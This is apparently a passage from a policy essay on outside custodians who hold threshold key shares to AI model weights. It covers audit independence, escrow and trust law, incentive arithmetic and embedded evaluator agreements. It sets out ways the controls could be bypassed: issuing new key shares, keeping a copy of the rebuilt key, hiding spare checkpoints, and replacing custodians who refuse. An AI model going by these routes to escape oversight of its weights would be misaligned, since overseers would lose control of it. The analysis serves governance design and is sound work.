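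The keyholders' boxes are in ICANN's own buildings, and the keyholders have less control than they appear to. When the pandemic stopped travel in April 2020, several of them sent their keys to ICANN in tamper-evident bags, and staff used the keys while the owners watched remotely. The staff signed nine months of material at once to avoid having to repeat this soon. This was a sensible response to an emergency, and the video and sealed bags made secret misuse difficult, but ICANN's staff had everything they needed to operate the device. An AI company in a crisis would have good reasons to ask for the same favour, so AICPA's refusal to make an exception for emergencies seems wise.

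### The trustee on whom Wirecard's auditor relied

Separating the roles doesn't help if the auditor never checks whether the custodian holds the assets. The German payments company Wirecard claimed to have about €1.9 billion in bank accounts in Asia that a trustee managed for it. Its auditor, EY, didn't hold the money, so it had no custody decisions of its own to defend.

The Financial Times reported that for several years EY relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard itself, instead of getting confirmation directly from the Singapore bank where most of the money was supposed to be. Wirecard then claimed that a new trustee had moved the money to two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020 both banks said that the documents showing the deposits were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. The money had probably never existed. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts,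 and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

EY correctly described the affair as an elaborate fraud designed to deceive investors and auditors. Singapore prosecutors charged a director of the trustee company with falsifying letters about the balances. But a direct reply from a bank would have been much harder to forge than a letter from a trustee the client had introduced.

An AI company could use the same trick with key shares. It might announce five independent custodians when two had passed their shares to the chief executive or had never received any. An auditor who wrote to addresses supplied by the company would get letters confirming that all five held their shares.

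Cryptography allows a better check than Wirecard's auditor had. When a program splits the key, it can publish a kind of fingerprint of each share, which is of no practical use for working out the share. The auditor can later send a custodian a fresh random number. The custodian can use that number to prove, as no letter could, that it knows the matching share, without revealing it.

The proof shows that the custodian has its share, but the company could still have a copy. To rule that out, the auditor would need to have been present when the program split the key, as auditors are at root key ceremonies, and to have checked that the program erased the original. The auditor would also need to find the custodians' contact details itself.

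### The case for combining the roles

A serious argument for letting evaluators hold keys anyway is that they understand the models. Suppose a team asks to train a version of a model without its safeguards for cyberattack research. A bank or law firm holding a share of a key would see a plausible purpose and the right signatures. An evaluator that had tested the model might know that the ordinary version was good enough for the experiment and that the modified one could attack real systems. It would know which questions to ask and could tell when an answer made no sense.

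Very few organisations have this knowledge, and a newcomer could take a year or more to acquire it. Using one group for both roles also means fewer outsiders know the company's secrets.

In other fields, the person who inspects something commonly also has the power to stop it. A government meat inspector, for example, examines carcasses and can stop the production line. Few people would want that decision made by a second official who hadn't seen the meat. But the inspector doesn't also write the official report on whether the inspectors did their job properly.

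This suggests treating model testing, access decisions and the audit of those decisions as three jobs instead of two. One evaluator could test a model and hold a key share, though it would have a moderate conflict of interest, since it might be slow to conclude that a model was dangerous after approving wide access to it. The conflict would be much worse if it also audited its own approvals. Its expertise doesn't justify this, because a different evaluator could do that audit.

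An evaluator could also advise the custodians without holding a share. The AICPA lets auditors advise a client and even attend its board meetings as non-voting advisers, as long as management makes the decisions. Custodians who didn't have to follow the evaluator's advice could get most of the benefit of its knowledge and would still be responsible for each approval. But if they always followed the advice, the evaluator would have a custodian's power without the responsibility, and shouldn't audit the results.

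### Separate firms, walls and waiting periods

Hiring separate firms for custody and auditing is the most reliable remedy because it removes the self-review threat completely. Its main drawback is that it requires more qualified groups. If all five custodians had to be expert evaluators, each AI company would need six such groups, five to hold shares and one to audit. If only one custodian had to be an evaluator and the others could be organizations such as universities and banks, the company would need two, that custodian and the auditor. The company would still pay all of the custodians and the auditor, which could lead them all to be lenient.

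A firm might offer instead to put its custody and audit staff in separate teams that can't see each other's files. This can stop auditors from learning what they shouldn't know, but both teams still work for the same owners. If the auditors find that their colleagues wrongly approved requests, the whole firm suffers. GAO treats the offices and units of an audit organisation as one for this reason, and AICPA's custody rule also covers the member's whole firm.

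IESBA accepts using separate staff as a possible safeguard for some computer services when the client is a private company. If the client is of public importance, which includes every company with publicly traded shares, the firm can't provide those services at all where they might create a self-review threat. This stricter rule would apply to an AI company that listed its shares. Separating staff within the firm is therefore better than nothing, but it is a poor basis for trusting an audit of access to the weights.

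A second auditor just for custody is more promising. The firm that holds a key share could keep auditing the company's training methods or safety tests, while another firm audited every decision to open the weights. The second auditor would have to read the original requests and logs, because the first firm's summary could leave out awkward cases.

In a small field, firm A might audit firm B's custody at one AI company while B audits A's at another, which would give each a reason to be lenient with the other. IESBA gives a similar example of a self-interest threat, in which two audit partners review the quality of each other's work. Random assignment of auditors would make such pairs less likely, and a regulator could forbid them.

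An auditor can watch without holding a key share, as auditors do at key ceremonies. This takes little effort and can show the auditor details that might not be in the files later, such as how hard a custodian questioned a request or whether an executive lost patience with the delay. But if the auditor sits in on every request, people may take its silence for consent. *Nonattest Services* also counts ongoing evaluations of a client's controls as a management responsibility when they form part of the client's own monitoring. An auditor could avoid both problems by attending at random, saying nothing about individual requests and making sure the process works the same way in its absence.

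The remaining option is to let a firm change roles after a gap. International standards require a partner who led an audit to wait two years before reviewing the quality of that client's audits, and a former custodian might wait as long. The length of the gap matters less than which decisions the audit covers. If a firm gave up its key share at the end of 2027, another firm should audit that year, and the former custodian should never audit its own approvals. Similarly, IESBA says that when a firm has done earlier work for a client, having another firm audit the results can reduce the threat to its independence. A gap is also useful before an auditor becomes a custodian, because an auditor who hopes for a lucrative custody contract next year has a reason to be agreeable now.

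The former custodian's share must also stop working. In the earlier example, the key was 7 and the first custodian's share was 12. A program can pick a new curve with the same key, such as 7 + 5x + x², and give the remaining custodians and a successor the new shares 13, 21, 31, 43 and 57. Combining the former custodian's old share with the second and third new ones gives 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 31 = 4, which is the wrong key. Three old shares would still give 7, so if several custodians leave, the company should encrypt the weights with a new key and destroy every copy encrypted with the old one.

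## Can a paid custodian refuse the company's leadership?

Even a custodian that never audits its own decisions has an incentive to keep the company as a client. No AI company appears to have required its leaders to go through outside custodians to access its model weights, so most of the evidence comes from other people who had to judge or refuse whoever hired them.

| Checker | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who controls the evidence | What the checker can do | What happened |
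|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters of mortgage securities | Arranging bank | Arranging bank | Arranging bank | Arranging bank | Grade the security | Gave top grades to securities that later became junk |
| Enron's auditor | Enron | Enron | Enron | Enron | Refuse to approve the accounts | Approved deals it had helped design |
| Gujarat's auditors, old system | Factory | Factory | Factory | Auditor, unchecked | Report pollution | Reported many false passes |
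| Gujarat's auditors, new system | Researchers, by lot | Central fund | Not the factory | Auditor, with back-checks | Report pollution | Reported far fewer false passes |
| General Growth's independent managers | Borrower | Borrower | Borrower | Borrower | Block a bankruptcy filing | Borrower replaced two, then filed |
| Manager of the Chicago building | Borrower, through a staffing firm | Borrower, until it stopped | Nobody tried | Borrower | Block a bankruptcy filing | Court dismissed a filing she hadn't approved |
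| Mortgage trustees | Arranging bank | The loan pool | Investors, by vote | Loan sellers and servicers | Make sellers buy back bad loans | Rarely acted until investors pushed |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta at first, now mostly the Board | Meta, in advance | Trustees, but not over rulings | Meta | Overrule decisions on posts | Often overruled Meta, which obeyed and later cut funding |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic | Anthropic | Publish findings, with some redactions | Too early to tell |
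| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce, except for computing | OpenAI can let the agreement lapse | OpenAI | Publish findings on released models | Too early to tell |

In all the clear failures, either the party under scrutiny or the bank that arranged the deal chose the checker, and could hire a different one next time. The investors, lenders and neighbours who relied on the checker had little say in the choice.

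These watchdogs failed in different ways, though. Rating agencies raised ratings to keep the banks' business. Andersen had an interest in defending its own advice. General Growth's managers never got the chance to refuse, so a prepaid fee wouldn't have helped them. Mortgage trustees kept their jobs and fees but had almost no duty to look for problems. A custodian's contract would have to guard against all of these failures.

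### Does payment corrupt?

Payment alone does not seem to be enough to corrupt a checker. The Oversight Board was not timid, although its money came from Meta. Many accounting firms reported violations by the European platforms that hired them. When S&P began charging bond issuers, its ratings rose by only about a fifth of a category, in a market where issuers had few other ways to influence it.

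Having someone other than the company pay the custodian doesn't guarantee independence either. In the Kingston Square bankruptcy, the lender's side paid the director, and he favoured the lender. In the Chicago case, the manager was unpaid and inattentive, but his veto held because the lender went to court. A custodian may need less courage to refuse the company's leadership if someone else is ready to enforce the refusal.

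These cases don't show that the fee is harmless. The Oversight Board could rarely hurt Meta much, and the researchers in Gujarat changed the fee along with several other things, so the fee may have mattered a great deal there. A fee seems most dangerous when the payer can easily give it to someone else.

The newest agreements show how much influence a company can keep over assessors it doesn't pay. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment for the six-week pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing and provide devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for further access. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

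Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. There isn't one for funding outside custodians either, so the first companies to hire them will probably write their own terms.

### A custodian who cares only about money

Suppose a chief executive asks a custodian to approve a request that the custodian knows is improper. If it refuses, the company may dismiss it. If it approves, it may later have to pay a penalty. A custodian that cares only about money refuses when

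d × V < q × F,

where d is the chance that refusing leads to dismissal, V is the present value of the profit it would then lose, q is the chance of a penalty for approving, and F is the size of that penalty.

Say the work brings in $0.6 million of profit a year for five years. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that is worth

0.6/1.1 + 0.6/1.1² + 0.6/1.1³ + 0.6/1.1⁴ + 0.6/1.1⁵ ≈ $2.27 million

today. With a 60 percent chance of dismissal, refusing costs the custodian about $1.36 million on average. If approving carries a 5 percent chance of a $10 million penalty, the expected cost is only $0.5 million, so the custodian approves.

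The hope of future profit was supposed to encourage rating agencies to be honest, but it encourages a custodian to give in, because that profit would come from the company making the request.

Changing the contract changes the result. All these figures are invented, but they show which terms matter.

| Terms | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of approving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fees, $10 million penalty | $1.36 million | $0.5 million | Approve |
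| Prepaid, non-refundable fees, $10 million penalty | $0 | $0.5 million | Refuse |
| Yearly fees, $50 million penalty | $1.36 million | $2.5 million | Refuse |
| Prepaid fees with hope of renewal, $10 million penalty | $0.85 million | $0.5 million | Approve |
| Yearly fees, $50 million penalty, custodian worth $5 million | $1.36 million | $0.25 million | Approve |

Prepayment works because a dismissed custodian keeps the money, but it stops working if the custodian hopes for a second five-year contract on the same terms. That contract would be worth about $1.41 million today, and if a refusal makes renewal 60 percentage points less likely, the custodian again has more to lose by refusing. So prepaid fees should come with a single term that the company can't renew. Italian auditors became more cautious in their last term, which suggests that this might work in practice.

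The larger penalty works only if the custodian can pay it. A bank could pay $50 million, but a small non-profit worth $5 million would lose $5 million at most. Insurance could cover the rest, though the custodian would then have less reason to fear the penalty.

Catching more wrongful approvals may be easier than raising the penalty. With yearly fees and a $10 million penalty, the custodian refuses once the chance of a penalty exceeds about 14 percent. Raising the penalty alone would have to bring it to about $27 million to get the same result. Surprise checks of the access records would help catch wrongful approvals, if the company doesn't choose when the checks happen.

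### Conscience, reputation and bias

The model leaves out conscience. Under the original terms, approving leaves the custodian about $0.86 million better off than refusing. Someone who would give up more than that to avoid helping with a serious wrong will still refuse, and many people probably would if they were sure the request was improper. But the custodian may be a firm, where the employee handling the request may have to persuade colleagues who care more about the contract.

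A custodian known for refusing improper requests might attract work from regulators or insurers, but AI companies might avoid it. If AI companies choose the custodians, a reputation for strictness could lose a custodian clients.

Outsiders also need to know when a custodian has refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A custodian could likewise publish how many requests it received and refused, and whether the company tried to replace it. This would make dismissing a custodian more embarrassing, and so less likely, without revealing trade secrets.

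Unconscious bias is harder to address because it changes how risky a request seems. Suppose the custodian's wish to keep its client leads it to put the chance of a penalty at 1 percent when it is really 5 percent. The expected cost of a $50 million penalty then seems to be $0.5 million instead of $2.5 million, and the custodian approves the request. Moore and colleagues made a similar argument about auditors. One remedy is for the custodian to write down, before it knows who will make the requests, which ones it would refuse.

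People at the custodian may also hope for rewards outside the contract. A job at an AI company, with shares, could be worth more to one person than the custodian's entire fee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols for assessors. Custodians would need both, and the cooling-off period would have to cover the custodian's owners and the staff who decide on requests.

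### Five custodians under the same pressure

Suppose the company needs three approvals from five custodians, and each has a 0.3 probability of giving in to an improper demand, independently of the others. The chance that at least three give in is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 16 percent.

There are 10 ways to pick three custodians out of five and 5 ways to pick four. The risk is about half what it would be with a single custodian.

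But all five have the same client. Suppose the company can also sway all of them together with probability 0.2, perhaps by threatening to end the whole custody programme. The chance of improper access rises to

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.16 ≈ 33 percent.

This is slightly worse than relying on a single custodian who gives in 30 percent of the time but is immune to the shared pressure.

Adding more custodians doesn't solve this. With nine custodians and a threshold of five, the chance that enough of them give in independently falls to about 10 percent, but shared pressure raises the total to about 28 percent. The risk can't fall below 20 percent, however many custodians the company adds. And if each custodian is more likely than not to give in, a majority rule can be riskier than relying on a single custodian. If each has a 60 percent chance of giving in, at least three out of five will do so 68 percent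 of the time, even without shared pressure.

Custodians might have more in common than their funding. They could all hear the same false story, such as that a rival is about to steal the weights and only the chief executive can move them in time. They might also come from the same small field. Apollo Research had worked with OpenAI on several studies before its embedded pilot, and other qualified groups are likely to have similar ties to the companies. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, according to The Straits Times.

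AI tools could be another weakness that custodians share. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who wrote that the output of the AI agents they relied on was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". If five busy custodians used the same AI model to screen requests, they could all miss the same problem. The risk would be greater if the model came from the company making the request.

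Using different payers would help somewhat. Suppose the company pays only two custodians and can sway only those two together, while an independent fund pays the other three. Even if the company sways both, it needs at least one of the other three to give in, so the chance of improper access falls from 33 percent to about 26 percent. Most of the remaining risk comes from custodians giving in separately.

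Giving the custodians different sources of information might help more, especially if an executive lies to them. Sydney Von Arx, who criticized OpenAI's agreements in an NPR report carried by MPR News, said employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. If even one custodian could question staff privately and tell the other four what it learned, an executive would find it harder to deceive them all.

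### Escrow agent or trustee?

What a custodian may refuse also depends on its legal role. A company could hire it as an escrow agent or appoint it as a trustee. Under American law, both hold property for others, but an escrow agent follows instructions, while a trustee must look after the beneficiaries' interests.

The California Department of Real Estate describes an escrow holder as a neutral third party that keeps money, documents or other valuables until specified events happen. When someone buys a house, for instance, the escrow holder keeps the buyer's money until the seller has met the agreed conditions. The escrow holder's main duty is to follow its instructions faithfully.

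The California Supreme Court's *Summit Financial Holdings, Ltd. v. Continental Lawyers Title Co.* (2002) shows how narrow this duty can be. In 1994 a borrower took out a $425,000 loan from a lender called Talbert, which transferred its right to repayment to another company, Summit. The borrower refinanced the following year. The escrow agent knew about the transfer, which its own preliminary report mentioned, but it followed its instructions to pay Talbert, and Summit never received the money.

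Summit sued the escrow agent and won at trial, but lost on appeal and again in the Supreme Court. The court held that an escrow agent must comply strictly with the parties' instructions and "has no general duty to police the affairs of its depositors". It found no evidence that the agent knew of any fraud. Summit wasn't a party to the escrow, so the agent owed it no duty of care. The court worried that a wider duty would give escrow agents conflicting obligations and undermine a valuable business procedure.

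If an AI company deposits a key share with an escrow agent, the public, like Summit, is not a party to the escrow. Suppose the instructions are to release the share whenever the chief executive and the head of security sign a request. The agent must release it even if the request seems unwise, and anyone harmed as a result would probably struggle to sue the agent.

With better instructions, an escrow agent could be hard to sway. If it may release the share only after a named regulator approves, it must refuse a chief executive who lacks that approval, and it doesn't have to judge whether the executive is trustworthy. The regulator should also be a party to the agreement, so that the company can't change the instructions alone. An escrow agent is still a poor defence against a request that meets every formal condition but misstates its purpose.

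A trustee has a broader duty. *§4.2 Rights of All Trust Beneficiaries*, from a legal handbook, explains that a trustee must act solely in the interest of the trust's beneficiaries. Good faith doesn't excuse a breach of the trustee's duties. A trustee holding a key share would therefore have to consider whether opening the weights served the beneficiaries, however senior the person making the request.

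So it matters who the beneficiaries are. If the company is the only beneficiary, the trustee owes its loyalty to it. The public is too large and vague a group to name as the beneficiary of an ordinary private trust, but a trust can serve a stated purpose, as Meta's does. The trust would then need someone with the power to enforce that purpose, such as a state attorney general or a named independent body.

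The law also gives trustees some protection from whoever set up the trust. Utah Code's *Removal of trustee* (2025), which follows the model Uniform Trust Code, lets the trust's creator, a fellow trustee or a qualified beneficiary ask a court to remove a trustee. Grounds for removal include a serious breach of trust, unfitness and a persistent failure to run the trust effectively. Refusing the creator's wishes isn't a listed ground, but a company might describe a refusal as a failure of cooperation among the trustees, which can be one.

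A company can weaken this protection when it writes the trust. According to LexBlog (2017), the Code's standard applies when the trust document has no removal provision of its own, so the company could reserve a right to replace the trustee at will. But the text of the Code in the New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 111* doesn't let a trust waive the trustee's duty to act in good faith and in accordance with the trust's purposes, or remove the court's power to adjust a trustee's pay if it is unreasonably low or high. That power could help a custodian if the company had set the custodian's fee too low to cover investigating requests, as long as the trust had enough money to pay more.

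Even bond trustees have had duties almost as narrow as an escrow agent's before a default, because contracts and the law limited them. For model weights, the custodian should probably combine the roles of escrow agent and trustee. It could follow strict instructions for requests that are easy to describe in advance, such as copying the full weights to an executive's own computer, and have a trustee's duty to use its judgment on the rest.

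### New shares and spare copies

A custodian's legal duty to refuse means little if the company can bypass it. Issuing new key shares protects a company against a former custodian, but leadership could use the same procedure to remove one that refuses to comply.

Suppose three of the five custodians refuse a request. The company dismisses them, appoints three people it expects to agree, and gives each a working share. They approve the request. The original refusal has had no effect, even though no one has broken the encryption or ignored the three-of-five rule. General Growth similarly kept its managers' veto but replaced the managers.

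In a well-designed system, the company couldn't create working replacement shares alone, because that requires either the key itself or three of the existing shares. If three of the five custodians refuse to take part, the other two can't replace them.

This protection disappears if anyone at the company has seen the key. In the earlier example, the key was 7. Someone who knows that can pick a new curve, such as 7 + 3x + x², and give five colleagues the shares 11, 17, 25, 35 and 47. The first three colleagues can then calculate 3 × 11 − 3 × 17 + 25 = 7 and open the weights without the outside custodians. The old shares still work, so a custodian could prove that it held a valid share and never learn about the second set.

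The greatest danger may come when the custodians approve an ordinary, legitimate request. The secured machine then rebuilds the key that unlocks the weights, and if the company controls the machine's software, it could keep a copy of the key and unlock the weights again without the custodians' knowledge. To prevent this, outsiders would have to inspect the software, and the company shouldn't be able to change it without the custodians' consent. Issuing new shares of the key should also require separate approval from at least three existing custodians, with notice to an outside body.

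Slow replacement can have the same result. Suppose the custodians serve five-year terms, one term ends each year, and leadership picks each successor. After three years, leadership has chosen enough custodians to open the weights. Staggered terms give outsiders time to notice, but preventing this would require someone other than leadership to select the successors.

The company may not need a key if it has another copy of the weights. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at different stages of training. OpenAI's agreements give assessors access to some of its checkpoints, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A late checkpoint could be almost as useful as the finished model. The company may also have backups, copies on the servers that run the model for customers, and versions that researchers have modified.

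Suppose a company has 200 copies and secures each with 99 percent reliability. If the errors are independent, the chance that it secures all of them is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13 percent.

The chance that at least one copy is outside the custodians' control is then 87 percent, even though the company was careful and honest. A dishonest executive would need to hide only one copy. The safest approach is to encrypt every checkpoint as the computers create it, because finding every copy later would be much harder.

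Evaluators inside the company may be better placed than custodians to search for spare copies. According to Mother Jones, METR argued in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. Someone with that access could compare the company's list of models with what is on its machines, though a company that limits the search could still hide a copy.

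Leadership could also train a replacement model, but this would take a lot of money, computing power and time, and the help of many employees. A veto is still valuable if leadership has no quicker way around it, because it gives staff, directors and regulators a chance to object.

### When the custodian is the problem

The stronger a custodian's position, the more harm it can do by refusing legitimate requests. For example, engineers might urgently need the weights to fix a security flaw. A custodian could also be slow, hold out for a higher fee, or take a bribe from a competitor that wants the model delayed.

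Prepaid fees make this worse. A selfish custodian whose fee is secure loses nothing by refusing, while any approval risks a penalty, so it would refuse everything.

A smaller penalty for wrongful refusals could correct this. Suppose the custodian thinks there is a probability p that a request is improper. Approving an improper request has an expected cost of $500,000, as in the original model, and refusing a proper one costs $50,000. The custodian refuses when

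p × $500,000 > (1 − p) × $50,000,

or when p is above about 9 percent. If the penalty for wrongful approval rises from $10 million to $50 million, it refuses whenever p is above about 2 percent. So the larger penalty that made the custodian stand up to the chief executive could also lead it to block a lot of useful work. An outside reviewer, not the company, would have to decide which refusals were wrongful.

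Some caution is worth the delay, because a custodian can approve a request later but can't undo a theft. Most routine work shouldn't need a new decision each time, though. Custodians could give standing approval for customers to use the model through normal channels, and for security repairs that don't export the weights. They would decide case by case on rarer requests, such as removing a model's safeguards or giving a few executives exclusive access.

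The company has a reasonable objection to any veto. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators don't reduce its accountability and that the safety of its models remains its responsibility. An evaluator that only reports is consistent with that position. But if a custodian blocked a repair, it would be unfair to hold the company fully responsible for the result. Custodians who can delay urgent work should have to give reasons and meet a deadline.

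There must also be a way to remove a custodian that has lost its share, taken a bribe or stopped answering. LexBlog notes that courts traditionally required egregious conduct before removing a trustee. That standard protects a custodian from pressure, but it could keep an incompetent one in place. The Uniform Trust Code allows a court to remove a trustee who is not at fault if all the qualified beneficiaries request it and the court finds that removal serves the beneficiaries and is consistent with the trust's main purpose. A custody contract could use a similar test, with an independent body making the request instead of the company.

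Letting the company suspend a custodian is safer than letting it replace one. If the company suspends one of the five and the seat stays empty, it still needs three approvals, now from four people. It gains nothing by suspending someone who would have refused, and if it suspends three, too few remain to approve anything. The contract could therefore let the company suspend a custodian quickly when it suspects misconduct, as long as an outside body controls the replacement and the threshold stays at three.

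A company could still invent a complaint to remove a custodian that had refused it. Apollo's agreement addresses a similar problem over publication. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, but may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. A custody contract could likewise forbid the company to remove a custodian for refusing. Motives are hard to prove, so the outside body could presume that an attempt to remove the custodian soon after a refusal was retaliation unless the company showed otherwise.

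Disputes need a quick route past the executives involved. Transluce can take disagreements first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, and, if that isn't enough, to the committee directly. A custodian should be able to go straight to the committee and to someone outside the company, because the executives may be the ones demanding access. An emergency arbitrator could decide within hours whether a security repair was genuine. The arbitrator would need the same protection from dismissal as the custodians, since a company that could pick a new arbitrator during the dispute would have another way around the veto.
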